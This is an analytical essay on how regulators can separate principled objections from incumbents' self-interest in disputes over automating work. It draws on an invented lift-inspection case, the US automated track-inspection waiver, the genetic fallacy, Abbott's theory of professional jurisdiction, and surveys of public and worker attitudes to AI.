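# Telling principled objections from incumbent interest in debates over AI deployment

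## Why an objector's stake does not settle whether the objection is right

In disputes over automation, an employer, technology company or public authority proposes to give a task to a machine, and the people who now do the task object. Lawyers, anaesthetists and airline crews had such disputes in past decades, and drivers and mathematicians are having them now. An *incumbent* is a person or group that now does the work, or has status from it, and would lose from the change. A *challenger* is a developer, employer or rival occupation that would gain from it. Incumbents usually know the work better than anyone else, so their objections are worth hearing, but their stake in keeping the work makes other people doubt them.

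In an invented case, a city requires a qualified inspector to examine every lift once a month. A manufacturer has built a sensor box that sits on top of the lift car and records vibration, door timing and cable tension on every trip. The owners of the city's office towers ask the regulator to let them install it and cut human inspections to two a year. The inspectors' union says the box is unsafe. About 200 of the union's 300 members would lose their jobs, and the owners reply that the union would call the box unsafe regardless.

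The owners' answer is about the union. It may be fair, but the regulator learns nothing from it about the box.

### Sincere, true, weighty

The dispute confuses three questions: whether the union believes its claim, whether the claim is true, and whether, if true, it is enough to decide the matter. The answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

An objection can be sincere and false. An inspector with thirty years in the trade remembers the faults she caught by ear and seldom learns of the ones she missed, so she can honestly say that no machine could match her and be wrong. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on how this happens to honest people. In a series on legal disputes, experimenters randomly assigned people to play plaintiff or defendant and gave them the case to read. Although nobody had arrived with a side, their sense of what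 was fair leaned towards the side they were given. Babcock and Loewenstein traced the bias to selective evaluation of information. They also looked for it outside the laboratory. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, they wrote to school board presidents and heads of teachers' unions across Pennsylvania and asked each for a fair list of comparable nearby towns, which serves as a yardstick for pay. The bias appeared there too, among employers as well as unions, and was associated with stalled negotiations.

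An objection can also be insincere and true. Suppose a union officer who has never thought about lift safety finds an engineer's memo saying that the box has no sensor in the pit at the bottom of the shaft, where water collects. He uses the memo because it will save jobs, but the pit still has no sensor. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) supplied the best-known image of this. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and so do bootleggers, who pick up the customers. If Sunday closing reduces drunkenness, it does so whichever group lobbied for it. But Yandle, an economist, meant the image as a warning that a rule is very hard to remove once people with a public reason and people with a private one both want it.

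A stake is also a less reliable sign of insincerity than most people assume. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* reports two preregistered replications, with plans fixed before data collection, of a 1998 experiment by Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner. The 800 American and 799 British participants overestimated how much a payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood, by just under 0.6 standard deviations, and how much being a smoker shaped people's views on smoking policy. How much self-interest shapes opinions in general remains in dispute. ProSocial World's *We Like to Think People Vote Against Their Self-Interest* presents a book-length argument against the consensus in political science that it has little effect. A small payment for blood is also a much smaller stake than the loss of an occupation, so the replications support little more than caution about inferring people's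 motives.

The remaining question is how much weight an objection deserves. If the union points out that the box cannot notice when the emergency notice has fallen off the wall, the union is right, but a caretaker can solve the problem by taping the notice back up. Most cases are harder, as a similar real dispute shows. American rules require a person to inspect busier railway track twice a week. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, asked the federal rail safety regulator to cut this to twice a month and to add monthly runs by instruments that measure the track's geometry, such as its gauge and alignment. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), objected. *Norfolk Southern* (Altoona Mirror, 2026) quotes the union's claim that machines can detect only 26% of track defects and that only a person can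 find the other 74%.

Even if the figure is exact, it shows only that the railway needs some human inspectors, not whether they must come once or twice a week. An inspector who comes once a week still finds the 74%, some days later. The choice between the two schedules depends on how quickly such defects become dangerous, and on how many derailments the extra machine runs would prevent in exchange.

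In its decision letter of 5 December 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) addressed the two concerns objectors had raised most often, how frequently humans inspect the track and how long railroads have to deal with defects the machines find. It did not discuss anyone's motives. It allowed human inspections to fall to once a week, not twice a month, and gave railroads 24 hours to guard against an ordinary geometry defect instead of the 72 they had requested. It also capped defect rates at two per 100 miles tested, and at 0.1 for severe defects. A railroad that exceeds either cap must return to two human inspections a week until its track is back within the limits.

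### Motive and the genetic fallacy

Outside the regulator's letter, each side questioned the other's motives. *FRA Restores ATI Waivers. It's About Time!* (Vantuono, 2025) quotes a Washington Post editorial saying that the union "naturally" wanted to "maximize the number of dues-paying members". In *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision* (Cardwell, 2025), the union's president called the railroads' case "a political product designed to justify weaker regulation and higher profits". Both descriptions could be accurate, but neither would affect how safe the track is.

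Dismissing an objection because of the objector's stake is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) gives the standard reason why it is a mistake, which is that whether the cat is on the mat does not depend on whether a priest or a convict says so. Klement adds that the way a belief arose can show it to be false only if the process behind it is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it produces falsehoods much more often than truths. Wishful thinking is merely unreliable and, like a magic eight-ball, is sometimes right. So even proof that the lift inspectors believe what suits them would not be evidence that the box is safe.

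Motive can still weaken one kind of argument. Suppose the union has no test results and argues instead that three hundred experienced inspectors would hardly all be convinced the box is dangerous if it weren't. This argument assumes that the best explanation for the inspectors' belief is that it is true. The owners may then properly reply that fear for their jobs explains the inspectors' belief at least as well. Klement holds that such a reply commits no fallacy. If the reply succeeds, the inspectors' conviction no longer supports the claim that the box is dangerous, but the reply is not evidence that the box is safe.

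The philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) opens with Nazi Germany's public smoking ban, the first ever passed, which the tobacco industry later used to argue against bans elsewhere. The ban's origin is irrelevant because the independent evidence that smoking kills is overwhelming. Where no such evidence exists, Boudry argues, the origin of a belief is often very informative. If a friend with clinical delusions of persecution says that the CIA is tapping his phone, nobody takes the suspicion seriously. Boudry and Klement disagree less than they seem to. The friend's word gets no weight, so we judge his claim by how often the CIA taps the phones of people like him, which is almost never. For a new safety device, the corresponding background rate may not be low. How far to discount interested testimony is therefore a question of probability.

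The more a case rests on trust, the more the objector's motive matters. In June 2026 the track workers' union published *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (BMWED, 2026), a reading of the railroads' first monthly reports under the new arrangement. By its count, human inspectors had found about 3,573 defects and the machines about 454. Those numbers favor the union, but they come from reports that the railroads filed and the regulator committed to publishing, so anyone can redo the sum. The raw counts are still a limited comparison, because people look for many kinds of defect every week while the instruments measure geometry about once a month, and the counts leave out how serious each defect was. Pointing out these limits is a much stronger reply than calling the union self-interested.

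An objector's stake does not make up for missing evidence. *Pardon me boys, is this the Special Interest Express?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, attacks a rail union's demand for minimum train crews. It cites the regulator's 2016 statement that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were "safer or less safe", and then turns to the union's interest in its members' jobs. The regulator's statement weakens the union's claim, but neither the statement nor the union's interest shows that one-person crews are safe.

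A *principled objection* is one whose reasons would still count if the objector had nothing to lose. An *interested objection* is one made by someone who gains if it succeeds; it may be sincere, and it may be true. A single objection can be both. In a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), senators opposed to the railroads' request quoted the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates accidents. After a 2021 derailment in Montana, the Board had written that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". The Board has no inspection jobs to protect, so the union's reason would still count if the union had none at stake. That reason does not settle the dispute, because the regulator halved the inspector's visits rather than abolishing them, and the Board's sentence sets no minimum number of visits.

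### Livelihood as a claim of its own

Two hundred lift inspectors would lose their jobs, and that matters morally whatever the sensors can do. People build their lives around a trade, with a mortgage, a town and skills that nobody else will pay for. But "this will ruin us" and "this is unsafe" are different claims that call for different remedies. Severance pay, retraining or a slower timetable can address the first, but they don't protect a passenger in a badly monitored lift. A better sensor can protect the passenger and still leave 200 people out of work. It helps to ask what would satisfy the objector. If the union would drop its safety objection in return for a guarantee of jobs, then safety was not its reason for objecting, although the sensors may still be unsafe.

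In the rail dispute, union members argued both that automated inspection would not demonstrably improve safety and that it could put inspectors out of work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration slow-plays decision on expanding automated railroad inspection technology* (2025). The regulator had also mixed safety with job protection. Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (2025) describes an earlier proposal for a rule requiring railroads to ensure that automated inspection did not eliminate jobs. There is a possible safety argument for such a rule, since somebody has to go out and verify what the machines report, but that argument needs evidence. Without it, a job guarantee in a safety rule is a transfer to one group of workers that nobody has had to defend as a transfer.

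Ordinary competition destroys jobs all the time, and the losers have no veto. That seems a good reason to deny displaced workers a veto, but a weaker reason to deny them compensation, especially where the job existed because a public rule required it and a public body is now changing the rule. The size of the loss also varies. Cardwell told a House of Representatives committee that workers who once installed perhaps 200 railway ties a day by hand can now install up to 1,000 with machines, and that this mechanisation eliminated some of his members' jobs and created others. He is an interested witness, but his testimony does suggest that the union has experienced mechanisation before.

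### The stakes on the other side

Challengers deserve the same suspicion. Vantuono, who favours automated inspection, lists what railroads stand to gain: thousands of hours when track no longer has to close for inspectors, more traffic, and a better position against trucking. He also worries that they will waste the chance on "cost-cutting and headcount reductions". BNSF, one of these railroads, designs and builds its own inspection device, so it is both developer and employer. Regulators have interests too. After working among them, Yandle came to think that they try to minimise harm to themselves, including harm from making a visible mistake or annoying a legislator.

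The Federal Railroad Administration treated the railroads' promises much as it treated the union's fears. The railroads had said that the change would catch defects earlier, reduce injuries and improve efficiency, and the agency replied that it needed data to confirm each claim. It added that a fall in injuries among train crews would not show that fewer inspections protect track inspectors. A railroad that never reduces its human inspections cannot use its record to show that reducing them is safe.

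This last rule applies to both sides. Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August 2026, and two of that year's four derailments there happened afterwards. Those two derailments are not evidence against reducing human inspections, because the company said it had not reduced inspections in the region, according to the Altoona Mirror.

Even a regulator with nothing to gain can be biased. *Status quo bias* is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs. If a lift regulator keeps monthly inspections only because they have always been monthly, self-interest plays no part, but the decision is still bad. There may be a good reason for monthly inspections, and if so, somebody should be able to give it.

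### The order of work, and how to score it

A regulator who begins with motive tends to stop there, so motive comes late in the procedure. The regulator first restates the objection as claims that can be checked, then maps who would gain and who would lose control of the work, using the sociologist Andrew Abbott's theory of how professions compete for it. Next, the regulator applies the reversal test, from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, to expose status quo bias by considering whether a change in the opposite direction would be any better. The regulator weighs testimony from people with a stake, including challengers, only after these steps. Finally, the regulator arranges a decision that neither side controls.

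A procedure can sound sensible and still give bad answers, so Abbott's map and the reversal test need to be tested on disputes in law, medicine and aviation whose outcomes are now known. To guard against hindsight, the scorer fixes the date of each dispute and records the verdict each method would have produced from the evidence available then, before comparing it with later evidence. Each method is scored as right, wrong or giving no answer. Giving no answer is not an error, though a method that seldom gives an answer is of little use to a regulator with a deadline. A verdict that was reasonable on thin evidence but overturned by later evidence still counts as a miss, with the reason recorded beside it.

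The track dispute cannot be scored yet, because the waiver runs until December 2030 and in places like Altoona the railroad has not made the disputed cut in human inspections.

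## Restating an objection as claims that can be checked

The lift inspectors' union says that the box is unsafe. Nobody can check this because the union hasn't said what would go wrong, how often, or compared with what. The regulator's first step is to ask the union and write down an answer that specifies the task, the alternative, what to count and the period. For example, the claim "Over a year, dangerous faults will stay unrepaired for longer with the box and two visits than with monthly visits" could turn out to be false.

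Naming the task matters because people who object to a machine often object to only part of what it would do. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI, and why. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture. A marketer would use it for infographics but not for pictures of products for sale.

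The regulator then asks the union to set a *withdrawal condition* for each claim, which is a result that would make the union drop the claim. The owners should also say what result would make them take the box out again. Both sides should do this before anyone collects the evidence because, as Babcock and Loewenstein found, people who already have a side read the same evidence differently. Incumbents do sometimes offer such a condition, as a pilots' union did when it conceded that a third pilot might one day be unnecessary.

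Most people can say what would change their minds if somebody asks. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether developers should build particular AI systems, such as an AI lawyer or an AI telemarketer, and then had them complete a sentence saying when they would change their minds. Hardly anyone answered that nothing would. Across all the uses, 53.3% of the answers mentioned how well the system worked and 42.3% mentioned its effects on society, such as job losses. For systems that would take over a professional role, 50.6% mentioned effects on society and 46.4% mentioned how well the system worked. The unfinished sentence prompted people to name a condition, so the study probably overstates how open-minded they were.

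### Five kinds of objection

An objection often contains several claims, and evidence about one may not bear on the others. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes an illustrator's reply to someone who had announced on Twitter that they made a children's book with AI tools in a weekend: "apart from the ethics of AI and stolen artwork, kids deserve better!!!" "Kids deserve better" is about quality, and parents could test it by comparing books without knowing who made them. "Stolen artwork" is about who gets paid and who gave permission, so better pictures would not answer it. "The ethics of AI" is too vague to check unless the illustrator says more.

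Most objections to automation fall into five kinds. The table gives the lift inspectors' version of each.

| Kind | The union's claim | Evidence that bears on it | The union withdraws the claim if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: the machine errs more | Dangerous faults will stay unrepaired for longer | A year's trial of both schedules on similar lifts, counting faults by severity and days to repair | Dangerous faults stay unrepaired no longer with the box |
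| Accountability: no one answers for errors | When the box misses a fault, nobody will have to explain or pay | Contracts, insurance, liability law, the box's records | A named company accepts liability and keeps records that an investigator can read |
| Transition: skills or backup disappear | In five years nobody will be able to take over from a failed box | Yearly tests with planted faults, numbers of trainees, drills with the boxes switched off | Enough inspectors remain, and they still find the planted faults |
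| Distribution: the wrong people bear the loss | 200 inspectors will lose their living while the owners keep the savings | Inspectors' earnings before and after, and where the savings go | The owners sign an agreement that makes good the inspectors' losses |
| Intrinsic: a person should do this whatever the results | A human being should vouch for any machine that carries people | Whether the union accepts similar machines elsewhere, and its reasons | The union cannot say how a lift differs from the machines it accepts |

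A trial of a performance claim can mislead if it counts events that are too rare. Suppose that a lift seriously injures someone once in every 10,000 years of operation, and that the city tries the box on 400 lifts for a year. The most likely result is no injuries, with or without the box. By the rule of three, a standard approximation, zero events in 400 lift-years rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 400, which is 75 times the rate assumed here. The owners could therefore report no injuries even if the box were very dangerous. Worn brakes and faulty door locks are much more common than injuries, so the trial should count those.

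A lower error rate doesn't answer an objection about accountability, and ordinary people seem to treat errors and accountability as separate concerns. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 American adults judged a selection from 100 uses of AI and marked which of five qualities each use had: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. The five qualities were fairly independent of one another, and together they predicted very accurately how acceptable people found each use. The list doesn't include lost skills or lost jobs, so the study supports only part of the sorting above.

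Transition claims are hard to check because the harm arrives late. During a one-year trial the inspectors still have the skills they learned under the old schedule, so a good result is little evidence about year five. The union can reasonably withdraw its objection provisionally, on condition that the tests continue and that the old schedule returns if the inspectors start to fail them. The rail regulator's defect caps work in much the same way, bringing back the second weekly inspection when a railroad exceeds them.

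The first thing to check in a distribution claim is the size of the loss. The Bookseller reports a University of Cambridge survey of 258 published British novelists, in which 39% believed that AI had already reduced their income and 85% expected it to do so in future. Royalty statements could confirm or correct those beliefs. Compensation is harder to settle, because money may not replace everything that a job provides. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the research. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered up to 120% of it. So an inspector who turns down a generous settlement isn't necessarily bluffing about the loss.

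No trial result can refute an intrinsic objection, but the regulator can still examine it. Lifts once had human operators, and most no longer do. If the union accepts that change, it needs to explain why a person must inspect a lift when nobody has to operate it. It might answer that passengers can see a stuck door but not a frayed cable. That answer turns the intrinsic objection into a performance claim, which the trial can test. Other objections remain intrinsic under this kind of questioning because they concern what an activity is for, as when mathematicians say that the point of a proof is for people to understand something.

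### Friis and Riley on performance and principle

In their October 2025 working paper, "Performance or Principle", Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how much opposition to AI would disappear if the technology were good enough. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated ten randomly chosen occupations, giving 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

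Downes and colleagues explain that participants read each job's official title and description, then said whether AI should assist the worker or do the core tasks outright, given what AI could do at the time. Participants answered again after imagining an AI that outperformed people at those tasks at a much lower cost. They also rated statements such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Friis and Riley averaged seven such ratings into a repugnance score from 1 to 7. They called an occupation morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average score was above the midpoint of 4.

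Most raters supported automating 30.0% of the occupations with AI as it was, and 58.3% with better and cheaper AI. About 12% of occupations remained off-limits on moral grounds. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores from 5.91 for clergy and 5.86 for childcare workers down to 2.17 for file clerks. Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations resistance is about performance and will fade as AI improves.

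Resistance is somewhat more persistent than that conclusion suggests. Even with the superior machine, automation lacked majority support in 41.7% of occupations. If these include all of the 12% classed as repugnant to automate, then about 30% of occupations lacked majority support for a better and cheaper machine without being classed as repugnant. Some respondents may have been undecided, or may not have believed in the hypothetical machine. But the question also left out who would answer for the machine's mistakes, whether anyone would keep the skills to replace it, and what would happen to the workers. Those concerns don't clearly fit under either performance or principle. The study's overall shares are also more reliable than its results for any one occupation, since with 25 raters, a couple of changed answers can determine whether a majority supports automation.

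The study shows little about incumbents, because someone rating ten random occupations out of 940 is almost always rating other people's jobs. It doesn't test whether file clerks would drop their objections once a machine outperformed them, and they may know things about filing that the public doesn't. The results are still useful as a comparison. When childcare workers say that a person must look after children, a public that mostly has no such job to lose agrees with them, so the workers' stake can't be the whole explanation. This agreement doesn't make the workers right, because the public has its own interests, as customers who would pay less, and its sympathies are uneven. Friis and Riley found that the occupations facing resistance to AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many White and female workers.

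*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports a result that seems to conflict with the count of occupations with majority support. Most participants in its two studies did not oppose AI in the four applications they considered, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. Both findings can be true, because an occupation can have majority support while a minority opposes AI whatever its benefits. An occupation facing automation may contain many such people, and the two studies can't show how many.

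### What workers themselves say

The best evidence on workers' own reasons for objecting to AI comes from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs between January and May 2025. The survey opened with a spoken interview that asked how people envisioned using AI in their daily work, and 28.0% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of those, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, about twice the 23.0% who feared being replaced, and 16.3% cited a lack of human qualities such as a personal touch or creative control.

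Job fears may still matter. Workers were less keen to automate tasks where they worried about losing their job (a rank correlation of −0.22) and tasks they enjoyed (−0.28), though both correlations are modest. Shao and colleagues warn that some workers may not have answered frankly because they were concerned about their jobs or surveillance. A worker who fears replacement has reason to talk about accuracy instead, since it sounds better. AI agents have also improved a great deal since the interviews, so a complaint about accuracy from early 2025 needs to be tested again.

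*‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) uses a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 American employees to report why some workers did not use the AI tools their employers offered. The most common reason, at 46%, was that they preferred to keep working as they did. About four in ten had ethical objections, and similar shares worried about data privacy or doubted that AI could help. Fear of losing their job was a less common reason. Preferring one's present way of working doesn't belong to any of the five kinds, and it gives a regulator no reason to stop other people from changing. But the poll asked about declining a tool, which is a much smaller act than opposing one's own replacement.

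Surveys of artists come closer to studying a workforce under threat. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) covers 378 verified professionals, most of whom strongly opposed generative AI and refused in various ways to use it. They reported added stress and fewer job opportunities, so the survey alone can't show how much of their opposition would remain if the work came back.

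### Where restating goes wrong

The union may set a harder condition after the inspection machine meets the first one. That can be reasonable if the trial revealed a problem nobody foresaw. The regulator can ask whether the new condition responds to something the trial found, and whether the human inspectors would meet it. If they wouldn't, the union is holding the machine to a higher standard than its own members. Owners change their standards too, for example by promising fewer faults and then pointing to the savings when faults don't fall.

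Objections need different treatment when the people making them move from one complaint to another. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) follows Chinese digital painters over several years. By 2023 some of them thought AI images were as good as those of ordinary painters, and for professionals survival had come to matter more than aesthetics. By 2025 many were mainly concerned with labour and pay. Their complaint about pay may be sound even if they have lost the argument about quality, though a hostile critic could say they had swapped one excuse for another. The regulator should record the quality objection as withdrawn and consider the complaint about pay on its own evidence.

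Some objections stay too vague to test. In a Canadian survey described in Future of Good's *Will AI automation really kill jobs?*, a 63-year-old writer said that "companies are greedy". One checkable version is that owners will keep the savings from automation while prices and wages stay as they are. If the objector won't accept any checkable version, the regulator can't assess the objection. Still, vagueness can come from knowledge that is hard to put into words. An experienced inspector may feel that something is wrong with a lift without being able to say why. The regulator can ask her for a list of the lifts she distrusts, seal it, and see whether those lifts develop more faults than the others over the following months.

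Challengers are wrong to dismiss an intrinsic objection because nobody can measure it. Challengers who demand data assume that only outcomes matter, which the objector denies. Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, the first author of the moralization study, accepts that a duty-based objection to AI could be reasonable, and then asks whether it is. Answering that means arguing about the duty, including whom it protects and whether they want the protection. Intrinsic objections can also be abused, since a union whose performance claim has failed can say its objection was a matter of principle all along. The regulator should therefore ask for intrinsic claims at the start, along with the others, and be more suspicious of one that first appears after a failed trial.

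## Mapping who would lose and gain control of the work

Once the lift regulator has the union's claims in writing, the next step is to work out who would control which tasks if each side got its way. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) provides a vocabulary for this. Abbott studied the work professions do and how they stop others from doing it, whereas earlier sociologists had mostly studied how professions organise themselves. He called the link between a profession and its work *jurisdiction*. Carrigan's *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession* quotes him calling it "the central phenomenon of professional life".

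Abbott treats the professions as one connected system. When a profession gives up or loses control of a task, another takes it over and may neglect some of its older work. Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, lists events that can cause this, including new technology, new kinds of company and social movements. The temperance movement, for instance, took over the problem of alcoholism from doctors. Neighbouring occupations feel the effects most, so the regulator should look beyond the inspectors and the owners for others who may want control of the work. The mechanics who repair lifts may want some of the inspectors' work, and the manufacturer may want to be the only firm that can read the box's records.

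### How occupations hold and seize tasks

Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, which classifies a problem, treatment, which acts on it, and inference, which connects the two when the connection isn't obvious. An inspector who hears scraping and blames a worn part is making a diagnosis. Replacing the part is treatment, and deciding whether the lift can run until the new part arrives takes inference. The box would do some of the diagnosis, but the owners also want to remove ten visits a year, at each of which an inspector could have made inferences that the box doesn't.

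Professions have a reason to describe their work as inference. Carrigan, in *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link*, quotes Abbott's warning that "too absolute an association between diagnoses and particular treatments" may lead to demands to delegate the work. If scraping always means a new part, a clerk with a chart can order it. Inspectors therefore gain from saying that every lift is different, which may also be true. But if every case is a matter of judgement, the profession will struggle to show that its methods work. The regulator can check by giving several inspectors the same readings and seeing whether they order the same repair. Where they depart from the chart, later fault records should show whether they were right.

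Abbott argues that abstract knowledge distinguishes a profession because it lets the profession claim a problem by redefining it. Teachers and social workers used to deal with inattentive children, until doctors redescribed the inattention as a disease, hyperactivity, and began treating it. Abbott calls this *reduction*. Challengers use it too. When the manufacturer says that lift safety is really a matter of data, it reduces the inspectors' work to something it already knows how to do. The reduction may be sound for cables, but it fails for water in a pit that has no sensor.

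A profession may struggle to keep control of a task if its knowledge is too abstract or not abstract enough. The clergy could explain any human problem by divine will and recommend prayer, but, as Nnona points out, they couldn't easily show that prayer had solved it. Clients also tend to regard skill without theory as mere craft, which is a problem for the inspector who finds faults by ear. A manufacturer with graphs may beat her in a public argument even if she finds more faults, so the regulator shouldn't take her weak standing as evidence that her objection is weak.

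### Arenas and settlements

Occupations claim control of work in the workplace, before the public and in law. Newcomers often start quietly in the workplace, with clients whom the incumbents neglect. English physicians concentrated on wealthier patients, and surgeons and apothecaries built up their trades by treating other people. Incumbents usually respond by accusing the newcomers of quackery. The newcomers then try to win over the public, often by appealing to whatever it admires at the time, such as efficiency, and may eventually seek a change in the law.

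An agreement in one arena may have little effect in another. Between 1937 and 1944, American lawyers made national agreements dividing work with debt collectors, insurance agents, estate agents and accountants, among others. Abbott's *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) gives these agreements little space because he found that practitioners in the other occupations ignored them, at least at state level. Similarly, a city could require two thorough human inspections a year, and inspectors could sign off without inspecting thoroughly.

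A contest ends, for a time, in a *settlement*. *Future of professional work* (Sako, Qian and Attolini, 2022) lists the types of settlement that Abbott distinguished. The table gives five of them, with a version of each for the lifts.

| Settlement | Earlier example | In the lift dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Medicine and hyperactivity | Only inspectors may judge whether a lift is safe |
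| Subordination | Nurses under doctors | Technicians read the box's alarms under an inspector's supervision |
| Division of labour | Lawyers and accountants over tax | The box monitors cables and doors, and inspectors examine the rest |
| Advisory control | Clergy advising in medicine and psychiatry | The owners decide, after hearing an inspector's advice |
| Division by client | Physicians for the upper class, surgeons for the middle class, apothecaries for the lower classes | Inspectors keep the hospitals, and the box takes the office towers |

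Abbott also recognised intellectual control, in which a profession governs the knowledge behind a task but lets others carry it out. The inspectors would have this kind of control if they wrote the testing standards and another trade applied them.

Sako and colleagues object that Abbott presents settlements as the outcomes of turf wars and says little about which settlement a profession prefers. They distinguish *protective* control, which shields a profession from depending on others, from *connective* control, which lets it work with equals. They tested this distinction with online job adverts from 2014 to 2020, and their comparisons included American law, where control is more protective, and British law. The adverts supported their prediction that protective control keeps digital tasks with lawyers and their paralegals, while connective control passes more of them to people such as data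 scientists. If the same technology can lead to different settlements, the regulator can't work out what the inspectors want by studying the technology alone.

### Drawing the map

The map consists of the answers to five questions.

1. *Which task do the two sides contest?* In the lift dispute it is part of the diagnosis, plus whatever else an inspector does on the ten visits that would disappear.
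2. *Who claims it?* The answer should include people who would gain but have not spoken, such as the manufacturer.
3. *In which arena does each side press its claim, and does it make the same claim in all of them?* If the union tells newspapers that the box is dangerous while its members rely on one at work, the regulator should ask why.
4. *Which settlement does each side want?* The union wants full control. The owners want a division of labour that needs far fewer inspectors.
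5. *Does the remedy each side asks for fit the harm it alleges?*

The fifth question is the most useful. If the union's complaint is that the box can't detect water in the pit, the regulator could solve that by requiring either a pit sensor or a monthly visit by someone who looks in the pit. Banning the box would go much further, because it would also end the cable readings. Allowing only qualified inspectors to read the box's records would keep inspectors employed but wouldn't help detect water, because the records don't cover the pit.

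The clearest sign that a remedy protects incumbents' territory is that it excludes rivals regardless of their results. It typically specifies who must do the work but not how well, and includes no test that a newcomer could pass. It may also exempt incumbents from a standard they want to impose on the machine. A remedy that protects clients usually sets a required result, applies to everyone who does the work, and ends when the danger does. The rail regulator's caps on track defects are an example, because a railroad must stay under them whether people or instruments find the defects.

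The regulator can also ask the union whether it would accept monthly visits by fire officers with the same training. If the union refuses and can't say what the officers would miss, it is asking for jobs as well as inspections, and the regulator can deal with the two requests separately.

Some rules that require a qualified person to do the work are still reasonable. When accidents are too rare to base a standard on, a qualification may be the best substitute. The regulator should then ask for evidence that qualified people do the work better and find out whether a rival could earn the qualification.

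The same test applies to the owners. If they asked for a rule that every inspection must record cable tension on every trip, the rule would exclude all human inspectors, however many faults those inspectors find. If the owners say that human inspectors miss too much, adding the box to monthly visits would answer that complaint. Cutting the visits saves money, which is a legitimate aim, but the owners should argue for it on that basis.

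Finally, the regulator records whether each remedy fits the harm, misses it, or goes further than the harm requires, or notes that the map is inconclusive. A regulator who records that a remedy goes too far is predicting that a narrower one would protect passengers equally well. Later evidence can show that the prediction was wrong, so the map can be scored on past disputes.

### Lawyers, accountants and the limits of fit

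Nnona's own subject is a good test of the fifth question. In the 1990s the large accounting firms wanted to form partnerships with lawyers, but the American Bar Association's model rules, which forbid lawyers to share fees with non-lawyers, stood in the way. Opponents of the partnerships said the rule protected the profession's core values, and they feared that accountants would come to control law firms.

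The rule barred more than was needed to prevent outside control, including passive investors and firms that lawyers would run. Even Bernard Wolfman, who strongly opposed the accountants' plans, told the association's commission in February 2000 that he could accept mixed partnerships in which lawyers kept financial and managerial control. His version fits the alleged harm better, though it also leaves lawyers in charge. The commission recommended relaxing the rule that July, but the association's House of Delegates rejected the recommendation.

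The accounting scandal at the energy company Enron broke in late 2001. It implicated major accounting firms and suggested that selling other services to the companies they audited had damaged their integrity. So mixing professions in one firm could do harm, as the lawyers had said. But the scandal was about auditors, and doesn't show that clients needed protection from firms run by lawyers. A regulator using the map in 2000 would have seen that the rule was too broad, but would have had to examine the accounting firms' conduct to foresee the scandal.

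### How professionals have responded to AI

*How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence* (Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, 2023) is an early record of professionals defending their work against AI. Between 2018 and 2020, the researchers studied mid-sized accounting and law firms in England. They read 876 articles and reports, held 34 scoping interviews, and then interviewed 51 people in depth at firms already adopting AI.

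The professionals defended their control of the work partly by narrowing what they claimed. Software could now search contracts for awkward clauses and check the transactions in an audit, so they gave up their claim to those tasks. "It's basically admin, it's not being a lawyer," a law firm's innovation manager said. They then defended the remaining work more insistently, describing it as judgement. One partner spoke of a kind of professional judgement that "no machine can ever do".

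Accountants and lawyers also claimed new work. Because software could check all of a client's transactions instead of a sample, accountants began advising clients on how to run their accounts departments. One law firm analysed a client's employment disputes and sold the client training for its managers. This work depended on technologists, so firms began bringing them to client meetings that only qualified professionals used to attend. Some firms changed their rules so that technologists could become partners. Faulconbridge and colleagues called the outcome a new settlement and wrote that it was not leading to mass redundancies at that point.

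So incumbents don't always try to keep everything. But junior staff had done much of the work that the firms gave up, and the people who called it admin were often senior. Of the 51 people in the main round of interviews, 18 were partners or directors, 17 worked in technology or operations, and 16 were other lawyers and accountants. The map needs separate entries within a profession for the partner who keeps the client and the trainee who loses the task she would have learned from. The study also selected firms that had taken up AI, and Faulconbridge and colleagues acknowledge that other firms may simply have resisted it.

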